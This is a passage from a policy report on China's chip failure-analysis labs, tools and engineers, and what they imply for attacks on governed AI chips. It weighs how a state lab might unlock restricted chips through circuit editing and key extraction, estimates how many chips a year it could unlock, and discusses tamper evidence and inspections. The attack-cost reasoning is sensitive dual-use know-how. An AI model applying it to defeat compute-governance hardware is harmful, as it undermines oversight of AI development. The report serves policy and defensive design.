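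The TSMC dies could also explain the rise in yield that the *Financial Times* reported. If SMIC's yield stayed at 20 percent, but half of Huawei's wafers came from TSMC with a yield of 60 percent, Huawei's average would be 40 percent. It is unclear whether the newspaper's sources counted TSMC's dies.

The Ascend 950 should be a cleaner test, because Epoch AI expects its main dies to come from SMIC. But even large shipments wouldn't prove that the yield is good, because Huawei could reach its target while throwing away most of the dies. Epoch AI's estimates imply about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026. A wafer holds roughly 140 dies of this size, and about 54 would work at the higher defect density. Even if a quarter of the packaged chips failed, SMIC would need only a little over 4,000 wafers a month, and CSIS puts SMIC's 7-nanometre output at 20,000 wafers a month.

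None of this weakens the evidence from the phone chips. The physical structure seen in the teardowns showed that SMIC made the Kirin 9000S and 9030, and Huawei has sold phones with SMIC processors for three years. A process can have moderate yields on phone chips and very low yields on AI chips. Epoch AI calculates that a process with an assumed 70 percent yield on a small Kirin die would yield only 12 percent on a die of 800 square millimetres.

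### Imported machines, hired engineers and SiCarrier

SMIC's progress has also depended on foreign equipment. According to the policy journal *American Affairs*, SMIC pushes its Dutch lithography machines beyond their intended limits to make chips for Huawei, often with low and inconsistent yields. CSIS reported that SMIC had enough lithography machines but too few American tools for etching, deposition, inspection and measurement, and that the shortage of the last two helped keep its yield down. Zafar's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* cites CSIS as saying that SMIC has since eased its production bottleneck by acquiring more American tools. Some of any improvement in yield may therefore come from new machines rather than better diagnosis.

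Domestic equipment made up roughly 35 percent of the tools installed at fabs (chip factories) in China in 2025, up from about 25 percent a year earlier, according to *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026). This is probably the share of tools installed during the year, because for the share of all tools in use to rise that quickly, the total would have had to grow by 15 percent even if every new tool were Chinese. It is unclear whether the 35 percent refers to value or to the number of machines.

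China's share of the world market is much smaller. CSET's *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (2026) puts it at 12.6 percent for polishing tools, 10.2 percent for etching and cleaning, 9.8 percent for deposition and only 0.2 percent for lithography. CSET warned in an earlier analysis that these data rely on companies' own revenue reports and leave out tools that a corporate group makes only for itself.

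All these percentages are for production equipment. As with the quota for new chip factories, a fab could have a high domestic share and still use only imported microscopes in its failure-analysis laboratory.

The market data could miss the toolmaker SiCarrier. According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei created SiCarrier to copy foreign companies' machines, and has bought more than $9 billion worth of tools, both to equip its own factories and to take apart. They report that SiCarrier raised $2.8 billion, which is paying for factories that serve Huawei and employ its staff. They believe Huawei owns and runs these factories, but they present this as their own judgement, in an article that argues for stricter export controls.

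If they are right, Huawei needs its own failure-analysis laboratories for more than checking its designs. It almost certainly has some, since a company that has designed advanced processors for years has to examine the ones that fail. No public description of their instruments or staff is known. The temperature-testing equipment that SP Industries shipped to Huawei's chip-design company, HiSilicon, is useful mainly before anyone opens a chip. Copying an etching machine is also weak evidence of skill with chips, because it requires engineers who understand pumps, gas flows and control software, and they may never have used a focused ion beam.

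Some of the skill also came from abroad. In 2017 SMIC hired Liang Mong-song, who had helped develop advanced processes at TSMC and Samsung, as co-chief executive. Patel and colleagues describe a similar pattern at the Chinese memory maker CXMT, which recruited engineers from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron and learned production techniques from American and Japanese equipment suppliers.

Because China relied on imported tools and foreign training, it is uncertain whether it could repeat this progress with only its own resources. That reliance matters much less to what its engineers can do today, because the tools are already in China and experienced engineers can teach others. The knowledge is also spreading. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to its rival Hua Hong on government orders, so Hua Hong's engineers will also have to diagnose faults at this scale.

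### From one's own chip to someone else's

An engineer who diagnoses a chip for its designer has layout files that show what each wire does and where it runs, built-in test circuits that help narrow down the fault, and working chips for comparison. Someone studying a protected foreign chip has no layout files, and the designer has probably locked the test circuits.

In their teardown of the Kirin 9030, Ahmad and Wagner wanted to examine logic in the graphics processor, but one of their cuts landed in the memory beside it. They first took what they saw for an unusual kind of logic, with three fins of one type and five of the other in each row, and recognised the mistake only after analysing the chemical elements in the slice. The cut was still useful because it gave them measurements of SMIC's memory cells, but the same error could ruin a chip for someone looking for one security circuit.

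Teardown analysts needed only a handful of cuts, and no documents from SMIC, to work out how it prints its fins. A manufacturing process is relatively easy to study this way because the same structures repeat across the chip, so a cut in any of many places will show them. But a security circuit may occur only once, and what it does depends on how its wires connect through the layers above. To recover an unknown circuit, a laboratory has to remove the metal layers one at a time (the Kirin 9030 has 14), photograph a large area of each, and use software to trace the wires from one layer to the next. The American control on chip-imaging SEMs is meant to hinder this work. Engineers who trace factory defects rarely need to do it, so a rising yield provides almost no evidence of how well SMIC could recover a circuit.

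The manual skills transfer much better, because engineers in both jobs have to remove layers evenly, probe single transistors and cut a thin slice at a chosen spot. The fins in N+3 are 30 to 32 nanometres apart, compared with 25 to 30 in 5-nanometre chips. People who can prepare good samples of a Kirin 9030 should therefore need little further practice to prepare good samples of an H100.

Huawei may have another advantage with the H100. It was among the first customers for TSMC's 5-nanometre process until American restrictions ended that business in 2020, and Patel and colleagues believe that it has since had server processors made with the same technology. To design such chips, its engineers would have needed TSMC's files for the basic logic cells. The H100 is made with a customised version of a process from the same family, so Huawei's engineers could probably recognise many of its cells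 in an image, which would save a lot of time when reconstructing the circuit diagram. They would still have to find the security circuit and would probably ruin some chips, but a state laboratory could easily replace them because so many AI chips have been smuggled into the country.

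## The size and training of the workforce, from staff counts, courses and publications

China has no known census of its electron microscope operators or failure analysts. Partial counts suggest that tens of thousands of people can take a routine SEM image, but perhaps only a few hundred can probe single transistors in a modern chip. Whether China looks short of people depends mostly on which group one counts.

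### Partial counts

Tescan, an exhibitor, gives the latest figure for the national electron microscopy conference, held in Nanjing in October 2026, on its page *2026 National Conference on Electron Microscopy*. China Daily's *Ninth National Symposium on Cryo-EM and Structural Biology held in Harbin* (2025) covers a meeting of biologists who image frozen samples. Jiang and colleagues describe the chat groups for users of the SEM in Ningbo. Henan Zhongjingkeyi Technology's *EMCN* profiles a company that sells microscope supplies, such as the small grids that hold TEM samples. Wintech's half-year report, *2025年半年度报告* (2025), gives its staff numbers.

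| Group | Size | Main bias | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| National conference, October 2026 | About 2,000 expected | Includes all fields, misses most operators | Tescan |
| Frozen-sample symposium, July 2025 | Over 400 | Biologists only | China Daily |
| User groups for one SEM in Ningbo | Nearly 1,000 | Anyone at the institute who needs the SEM can join | Jiang and colleagues |
| Users of one company's supplies | Over 100,000 | Sales claim, "user" undefined | Henan Zhongjingkeyi Technology |
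| Wintech's employees, June 2025 | About 744 | Includes office staff and Singapore | Wintech |

The final attendance at the Nanjing conference is unknown. The conference attracts professors, students and salespeople who may never work on chips, while technicians who run dual-beam microscopes on factory night shifts are unlikely to get a week off to attend. Only one of the 16 sessions was about focused ion beams, and it covered materials science. If 2,000 people had spread evenly across the sessions, about 125 would have gone to that one.

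The supplier's 100,000 users would mean 8 to 23 people for each of the 4,300 to 12,500 imported SEMs and TEMs estimated earlier. That is believable, but the company may count everyone who has ever used its grids, including scientists who have someone else do the imaging.

No public figure is known for the membership of the Chinese Electron Microscopy Society, which organises the conference, or for China's share of the world's papers that use a TEM or a FIB. That share is probably large, because China publishes more materials research than any other country. But it would be an imperfect measure of the workforce, because researchers often rely on a facility's staff for the images and chip factories publish little about their failure analysis. Wintech is an exception, and had published more than 130 papers in industry journals by June 2025.

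### Estimates from laboratories and machines

Wintech reported 110 research staff in June 2025, or 14.78 percent of its workforce, which implies a total of 744 employees. The same calculation gives 567 a year earlier, so the workforce grew by 31 percent in 12 months. About 72 percent of its employees had at least a bachelor's degree. The research staff included 11 people with doctorates and 34 with master's degrees, and 94 of the 110 were 40 or younger.

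Wintech earned about 86 percent of its 2025 revenue from failure and materials analysis in mainland China, so roughly 640 employees may work in that business. It had 8.3 percent of the third-party market. If its rivals earn as much per employee, China's third-party laboratories employ about 7,700 people in this field. That number includes accountants and sales staff but excludes chipmakers' own laboratories, which could well employ more.

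The number of machines is a better basis for estimating the number of specialists. If each of China's several hundred to 1,500 dual-beams has one or two practised operators, between about 500 and 3,000 people can make a lamella. Many of them work on metals or ceramics and have never had to target a particular transistor.

Nanoprobing is a much smaller field. Wintech's nanoprobers each run an estimated 6,700 hours a year, which takes almost four operators working 1,800 hours each. A hundred nanoprobers used that heavily would need about 370 operators. With a single daily shift, 100 to 200 operators would be enough. The figure of a hundred nanoprobers is a guess, so these staffing estimates give only the order of magnitude.

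### Learning to image, cut and probe

Routine imaging is easy to teach. When new students and staff arrive, the Ningbo institute runs several group classes a week for one or two months, followed by individual help at the microscope. People who want to use the SEM outside working hours must log enough sessions, then pass a practical test and a closed-book exam, attend safety training and sign a statement of responsibility. Their certificate names the person and the instrument. Users have knocked a detector loose a few times without damaging it, but have otherwise caused little trouble. The institute excludes difficult work, such as mapping crystal orientation, from self-service use.

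University courses mostly teach the theory needed to interpret microscope images. At the Institute of Physics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a course in spring 2025 had at least 20 classes on subjects such as electron diffraction and image simulation, but only one on preparing samples. Vendors provide some of the missing practical training. In June 2025, Leica Microsystems (徕卡显微系统) and ShanghaiTech University held a day of talks with an afternoon of hands-on instruction, though for biological samples. Purchases of large microscopes usually include some training, as did Henan Polytechnic University's contract for a TEM.

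At the end of 2020 China made integrated circuits a separate academic discipline, and several leading universities have since opened schools for it. Their graduates understand how a transistor should behave, which helps them interpret a nanoprober's measurements, but few are likely to have used one. The plan for Qingdao's chip park includes a training base run jointly by industry and schools, according to Wintech's feasibility report.

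Wintech also trains people through an internal academy and a joint master's programme with the Singapore University of Technology and Design, which started in 2023 and covers chip design and failure analysis. It has more than 200 written procedures for particular techniques, which help new employees repeat known jobs. For difficult cases, Wintech says it brings together experts from several fields, and it compares this to hospital specialists consulting on one patient.

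No Chinese laboratory is known to have published how long its staff take to become competent at cutting lamellae from advanced chips or at nanoprobing. A reasonable guess is days to weeks for routine imaging, several months for reliable lamellae, and a year or more for nanoprobing on the newest chips. The time depends heavily on how often people practise. An operator who finishes four lamellae in a shift makes 12 in three days, while a student who books the dual-beam once a month and makes one per visit needs a year to make that many. Commercial laboratories and factories therefore probably produce experts much faster than universities do.

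Engineers who learned nanoprobing at a commercial laboratory in mainland China have probably had only a few years of practice. Wintech reports that its technique matured around 2024 and made it the first such laboratory able to probe single transistors. It introduced its SEM service around 2007 and its TEM service around 2018. Chip factories may have started nanoprobing earlier in their own laboratories.

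### Recruits from abroad and the 2022 American rule

China has shortened the learning period by hiring people who already had the skills. Wintech reports that most of its core technical staff have worked at well-known international chipmakers. It also recruits in Singapore, where its laboratory is close to foreign factories and equipment makers. The company announced in August 2026 that it still planned to build its research centre there, but with other funds instead of money from its share sale, to avoid waiting for approval of an overseas investment.

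Taiwan has supplied whole laboratories as well as individuals. Sushi Testing presumably kept most of the trained staff when it took over iST's Shanghai business. MA-tek's mainland laboratories let local engineers learn from a Taiwanese company without going to Taiwan. Taiwan has tried to slow the movement of individuals. In 2021 its labour ministry told recruitment firms to remove advertisements for jobs in mainland China. There is no known count of failure analysts who have moved from Taiwan, Singapore or the foreign microscope makers.

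Since October 2022, American citizens, permanent residents and anyone in the United States have needed a US licence to support the production of advanced chips at Chinese factories, even if no American goods are involved. For processors, the rule applies to factories making chips of roughly the 14-nanometre generation or more advanced. ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, told its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers while it studied the rule. A year later, the US government exempted Americans who work for companies based in the United States or certain allied countries, so the rule now mainly affects those employed by Chinese companies.

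The rule probably has a modest effect on failure analysis. An American working for a Chinese service company would need a licence to repair a TEM at one of SMIC's advanced factories. A Singaporean colleague wouldn't need one under this rule, though the limits on American parts would still apply. Chinese companies may have lost some senior engineers because of the rule, but it can't undo the training those engineers had already given. SMIC brought its N+3 process into production after the rule took effect.

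### Whether people or tools are scarcer

Wintech's list of business risks supports the view that China has plenty of capable people and lacks only the tools. In its 2025 half-year report, the company warned that foreign makers have a near-monopoly on instruments for chip analysis and that a trade dispute could cut it off from them. It did not list a shortage of staff as a separate risk, and it expanded its workforce by almost a third in a year. Average pay for its research staff rose by only 6 percent, to about 200,000 yuan for six months, which doesn't suggest intense competition for talent. However, an influx of young employees could have held the average down, and research staff are not necessarily the people who operate the nanoprobers.

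The opposing view is that experts who can work on the newest chips are harder to get than the machines. In mid-2025 Wintech was still funding research into better ways to find faults in 5- to 14-nanometre chips, although it already advertised that it could handle chips down to 3 nanometres. In April 2026 its board approved a plan to grant restricted stock, which companies commonly use to keep valuable employees. Wintech also cites the difficulty of finding and keeping skilled analysts as one reason for chipmakers to close their own laboratories. This is a sales argument, but customers who run laboratories would know if it were false.

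Government lists of scarce jobs are less helpful. Shenzhen's human resources bureau published one for senior chip-industry posts in July 2024, but it identifies qualified people mainly by salary. It may therefore reflect demand for highly paid chip engineers rather than a shortage of people who can prepare a lamella.

The shortages of nanoprobers and of specialists are also connected, because nobody can learn nanoprobing without regular use of a nanoprober. Wintech's new nanoprobers were already running overtime, so beginners probably had little time to practise on them. More machines would ease the workload and let more people become experts, though that would take a year or more. On present evidence, China has enough people for routine microscopy but too few specialists to diagnose faults quickly at many advanced factories at once. A single state laboratory could still assemble a team of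 ten good nanoprobing engineers, since that is a small fraction of even the lowest estimate above.

### Automation as a substitute for skill

Automation has gone furthest in sample preparation. On some chips, Thermo Fisher's newer dual-beams can already cut and thin lamellae without an operator. Tescan says the gallium column it took to Nanjing makes automated TEM preparation up to 40 percent faster. Faster preparation saves experts time, but less skilled staff can do the job only if the automation is reliable.

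Chinese makers have concentrated on automating SEM operation and image analysis. Besides its software for AI agents, Yidon Technologies has been developing what it calls an "embodied-intelligence" SEM since 2025. Huiran has an AI platform that handles the data from image capture to final result, according to the promotional article on 中华网. Such tools mostly replace skills that are already common in China, although they could free experienced people for harder work.

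Wintech's planned AI model is for diagnosis, where experts are scarcer. In its October 2026 reply to the exchange, the company described a library of past cases, a large model trained for failure analysis, and algorithms that predict the physical cause of a fault. It aims to base diagnosis on data instead of experts' experience. An engineer might enter a chip's electrical symptoms and first images, and get a ranked list of likely causes along with the best next test. That could let a junior engineer handle cases that now need a consultation.

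The project's budget is 81.6 million yuan, about what Wintech would spend on research in a year and a half at its mid-2025 rate. Wintech had already started preparing in the first half of 2025, when it spent 6.2 million yuan, almost a quarter of its research budget, on a system for labelling data from its cases. The exchange nevertheless asked whether the project might fail, and whether Wintech had the people, computing power and data for it. Wintech plans to hire more developers, so the project will at first increase its need for specialists.

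Access to data may be the hardest part. Wintech calls its customers' secrets the lifeline of its business, and some customers may refuse to let it train a model on data from their failed chips. The model would also work best on faults that Wintech has seen often. New transistor designs fail in new ways, so engineers would have to diagnose the first examples themselves.

Wintech's results up to mid-2025 show no labour savings yet. Revenue per employee was about 322,000 yuan in the first half of 2025, compared with 327,000 a year earlier. New employees and laboratories that did not yet have a full workload probably held the figure down, so it is more useful as a baseline for judging the model later.

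Automating sample preparation would leave China much more dependent on foreign suppliers than automating diagnosis would. Fully automatic lamella preparation is known only on imported dual-beams, so a laboratory that uses it to make up for a lack of skilled operators needs those machines and their maker's service even more. A diagnostic model trained on Wintech's own cases would keep working if the foreign suppliers left, but someone would still have to cut the sample and place the probe needles.

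## Published threat models of governed chips set against the evidence on China

Designers of governed chips mostly assume that a state can find the instruments and engineers to attack one, and the evidence on China supports this assumption. A state laboratory there could buy or rent a full set of tools and find people to run it. Ansari accepts this but argues that such attacks don't scale to thousands of chips at a reasonable cost. Much of the case for governed chips depends on this argument, because developers train leading AI models on thousands of chips.

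### What the threat models assume about states

A threat model sets out who might attack a system, with what resources and for what purpose. Ansari sorts attackers by their resources. A company that wants to avoid a licence fee will mostly look for flaws in software and firmware, the low-level code that starts and runs a chip. A well-funded non-state group can also measure chips' electrical emissions or disturb their operation, but only on selected chips. A state has failure-analysis laboratories, so it can probe a chip's wires, edit its circuits or reconstruct its design.

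*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, distinguishes three settings by how much attackers will spend and how much they mind being caught. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are keen to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial one, they spend a lot but still want to stay hidden. In an openly adversarial one, they spend a lot and don't care who finds out. O'Gara and colleagues adopt these three settings.

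The same state can be in more than one of these settings. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) treats a state that claims to be keeping a treaty as a covert attacker. If the chips also enforce the treaty, the state might break it openly, and could then assign thousands of experts to look for flaws. Smuggled chips in China are closer to the open case, because American inspectors can't visit them.

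*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) presents the most ambitious published design. It is designed mainly to counter a secret non-state project with about $1 billion, and the paper treats an openly hostile state as the harder case. The design aims to stop unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, so it could succeed even if an attacker unlocked a few hundred.

Existing protections are designed for even less capable attackers. According to Ansari, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND found that the security features of Nvidia's H100 don't protect the chip's own operation from physical attack. *BARE-AI* (2026), a recent proposal for detecting tampering with an AI model's stored data, excludes physical probing from its threat model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, notes that the main American standard for tamper-resistant security hardware, FIPS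 140-3, wasn't written with state attackers in mind.

Petrie and Aarne found only four devices on sale with the highest rating under the FIPS 140 standards. All are security processors, which hold cryptographic keys, and nobody has publicly broken them. Petrie and Aarne still think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, though they can't estimate the cost per device. A year earlier, the *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* had proposed mechanisms that would resist tampering even by states. An AI chip is also harder to enclose than a security processor, because it can give off up to 1,200 watts of heat.

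### How many chips a year

Ansari gives no figures for the scaling argument, but a simple formula can test it:

chips per year = tools × hours per tool × success rate ÷ hours per chip

Here "tools" means focused ion beams good enough for the work, and "success" means that the chip still runs afterwards, without its restrictions. If China used 200 tools for 6,000 hours a year each, each attempt took 40 hours, and half the attempts succeeded, it would unlock 15,000 chips a year. All these inputs, like those in the other rows of the table, are assumptions.

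| Case | Tools (assumed) | Hours per tool (assumed) | Success rate (assumed) | Hours per chip (assumed) | Chips unlocked per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 200 | 6,000 | 50% | 40 | 15,000 |
| One laboratory | 10 | 6,000 | 50% | 40 | 750 |
| Less machine time | 200 | 4,100 | 50% | 40 | 10,250 |
| Hard chip | 200 | 6,000 | 10% | 200 | 600 |
| Easy chip | 200 | 6,000 | 80% | 10 | 96,000 |
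| National effort | 1,000 | 6,000 | 50% | 40 | 75,000 |

The evidence is strongest for the number of tools and the hours they run. The earlier estimate for China was several hundred to about 1,500 dual-beams, so China could use 200 for this work, but many would have to come from factories and universities. The figure of 4,100 hours is the estimate for Wintech's machines. The whole difference between 600 chips and 96,000 comes from the success rate and the working time, and no laboratory is known to have published either for modifying a modern AI chip.

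China could run short of skilled operators before it runs short of tools. Running 200 machines for 6,000 hours each takes about 670 full-time operators. An estimated 500 to 3,000 people in China can cut a lamella, but circuit editing is harder, and probably far fewer can do it.

Whether 15,000 chips a year is a lot depends on what they are used for. Petrie and Aarne note that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips, which the illustrative programme could unlock in about seven weeks. Meta used 16,000 for its largest Llama 3 model, which would take about 13 months. Both models date from 2024. O'Gara and colleagues put a typical frontier developer's fleet at more than 100,000 H100s, and unlocking 100,000 chips would take almost seven years.

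O'Gara and colleagues put the working life of AI chips at around three years, so a programme that unlocks 15,000 a year could have at most about 45,000 in use at once. Under the easy-chip assumptions, the limit would be 288,000, enough for a frontier fleet.

Cost is a weaker barrier than Ansari suggests. At a 50 percent success rate, unlocking one chip takes 80 hours of machine time and ruins another. The machine time would cost roughly $11,000 to $90,000 at Wintech's hourly prices, and the ruined chip would add $30,000 at the 2023 price of an H100. Unlocking 15,000 chips would cost about $0.6 billion to $1.8 billion a year, which China's government could afford. But the same money would buy 20,000 to 60,000 chips at $30,000 each. The programme would make sense only if China couldn't get enough unrestricted chips from smugglers or Huawei at a similar price.

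These figures support a narrower claim than Ansari's. A state could probably unlock thousands of chips if each needed only a few days' work, but it would struggle to keep up with the largest developers.

### One secret for every chip, or one for each

The formula assumes that the laboratory has to repeat the work on every chip, but whether it does depends on the chip's design. If every chip of a model contains the same secret, such as a key that decrypts its firmware, the laboratory has to extract it only once. It could then unlock the other chips with software, and the number of ion beams in China would hardly matter. If each chip has its own secret, the laboratory must repeat the extraction for each one, although after the first it will know where to look.

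The average cost per unlocked chip is *R*/*n* + *c*, where *R* is the one-off cost of research, *n* is the number of chips and *c* is the cost of the work on each. If *R* is $1 billion, the size of the project in Petrie's threat model, research adds $100,000 to the cost of each chip if 10,000 are unlocked, and $1,000 if a million are. The first figure is more than three times the price of an H100. The attack becomes cheap at scale if the chips share a secret, because *c* is then close to zero. If each chip has its own secret, the average can never fall below *c*, which is $41,000 or more in the illustration.

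Some designs that protect each chip separately still depend on something all the chips share. Petrie and Aarne describe an enclosure whose own electrical properties generate the chip's key, so opening the enclosure destroys the key and the chip can't decrypt the firmware it needs. But if all the chips use the same firmware, an attacker needs only one unencrypted copy, which a single employee of the manufacturer could leak.

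Chips of the same design also share its flaws, and finding one may not require a state laboratory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, reports that researchers with small budgets have repeatedly defeated the security features of leading chip companies. One was a graduate student who broke a certified Intel security module with a laptop in 2020. A state laboratory might therefore be most useful at the research stage, where it could take apart a few dozen chips to find a weakness that others then exploit remotely or with cheap equipment. The scaling argument does not apply to this kind of attack.

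The difficulty of an attack also depends on its purpose. An attacker might need to break only one device to steal an AI model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. But if each chip signs its location reports with its own key, an owner who wanted to hide the location of 10,000 chips would have to extract 10,000 keys without destroying the chips.

Petrie tries to make an attacker repeat the work many times on each chip. The design scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling a simple but necessary operation. A block stops that operation unless it has recently received a licence with a valid digital signature. The blocks store only the public key for checking signatures, so a laboratory has no secret to extract. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

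The number of chips unlocked depends heavily on the success rate of each edit. Suppose an attacker must make 1,000 edits per chip, each edit takes half an hour, and one failure ruins the chip. If 99.9 percent of edits succeed, 37 percent of chips survive, and the 200 tools unlock about 900 chips a year. A success rate of 99 percent reduces that to about one chip a decade. These inputs are also assumed, and the assumption that one failure ruins the chip is too pessimistic for the attacker, because an AI chip can often keep working with a few faulty parts switched off.

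Petrie also argues that the features of advanced chips are smaller than common gallium beams can resolve. This is doubtful as stated, because makers quote resolutions of 2.5 to 3 nanometres and even the finest wires in these chips are more than 10 nanometres wide. But a cut is wider than the beam that makes it and can damage nearby circuits, so precision probably does limit the success rate.

The design has not been built, and it shifts some of the risk to the private key that signs the licences. Anyone who stole that key could unlock every chip that accepts it. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to sign together, using different keys for different batches of chips, and mixing several types of block so that one flaw doesn't defeat them all.

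### Tamper evidence as an alternative goal

Ansari argues that governance should aim to make tampering detectable, because a determined state can probably break some chips. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors can't physically prevent a country from diverting nuclear material but have a good chance of noticing. A tamper-evident chip might have a seal that nobody can open and close again without leaving a mark. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates tamper-evident chips as highly feasible within one to five years, but says they need to be paired with enforcement.

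Inspectors could check a random sample instead of every chip. If a share *p* of a fleet has been altered and they check *m* chips at random, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*. If a state altered 15,000 chips in a declared fleet of 100,000, inspectors who checked 20 would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. If they missed half of the altered chips they examined, they would need to check about 40 for the same chance. If the state altered only 1,000 chips, they would need to check about 300 for a 95 percent chance of finding one, assuming they missed none.

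Large-scale tampering is therefore the easiest kind to catch, which helps if the goal is to protect thousands of chips. It is also hard to keep secret, since the illustrative programme would need hundreds of operators, any of whom could reveal it. A state could try to hide altered chips by reporting them as lost, so inspectors would also need a register of who owns which chips. The seals would also have to be hard to break, and Petrie and Aarne mention that some Cold War seals were apparently breakable.

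Baker and colleagues treat tamper evidence combined with random inspections as the minimum for verifying a treaty through features built into the chips. They describe the security problems of such features as severe and unsolved, and suggest as an alternative separate monitoring devices that inspectors could attach to existing chips. Replacing a flawed device would be much cheaper than replacing the AI chip. They estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

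Tamper evidence is useful only if inspectors can reach the chips. If China agreed to a treaty that allowed inspections, it could work even though China's laboratories are good. It would do little about chips already smuggled into the country, because no inspector would check the seals. China's tools and engineers matter most for those chips, where the mechanism has to resist an attack or disable the chip when it detects one.

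### Should policy take China's access as given?

One view is that designers should assume Chinese laboratories have everything they need, because the tools are already there, they last for years, some are getting cheaper, and one good set is enough for research. On this view, governments should focus on making the chips harder to attack. Doubling the hours an attacker needs per chip has the same effect in the formula as removing half the tools, and it works against every attacker, not only Chinese ones.

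The opposing view is that one laboratory is the wrong measure, because unlocking a large fleet takes hundreds of very good machines, along with ion sources, spare parts and service, and China still imports most of the best machines. Petrie and Aarne list equipment availability among the factors that decide whether a physical attack can scale. If a cut in foreign service reduced each tool's running time from 6,000 to 3,000 hours, the illustrative output would fall to 7,500 chips a year. The American control on chip-imaging SEMs rests on similar reasoning.

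Those who assume China has access to the tools can reply that a government would protect its priority project from any shortage. It could move machines from universities and let factories go without. Limits on tools would also give Chinese toolmakers more customers, as happened with dilution refrigerators. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) describes a related problem with restricting AI capabilities: the cost of reproducing a capability falls after its first demonstration, so more and more actors have a reason to acquire it. If tampering with chips follows the same pattern, limits on tools would only delay it.

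Supporters of limits can answer that delay is valuable. O'Gara and colleagues point out that if each new generation of chips fixes the flaws of the last, attackers have to start again every two or three years. A one-year delay would then cover a large part of a chip's useful life. Better chips will also take a long time to arrive. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in governance hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace other chips in frontier AI development, counting from when a manufacturer starts work.

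Limits on failure-analysis tools could also undermine the agreements that governed chips are meant to support. China would be unlikely to accept an American-designed mechanism without checking it for hidden functions. Petrie proposes taking apart and imaging a sample of finished chips to look for unauthorised changes, and Baker and colleagues propose similar checks on monitoring devices. China would need good failure-analysis tools for such checks, though a jointly run laboratory might provide them under supervision.

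How much delay limits on China's access to failure-analysis tools could cause depends largely on the chip. The delay would be longest if every chip took many hours of precise work to unlock, and there would be almost none if extracting one secret unlocked every chip.
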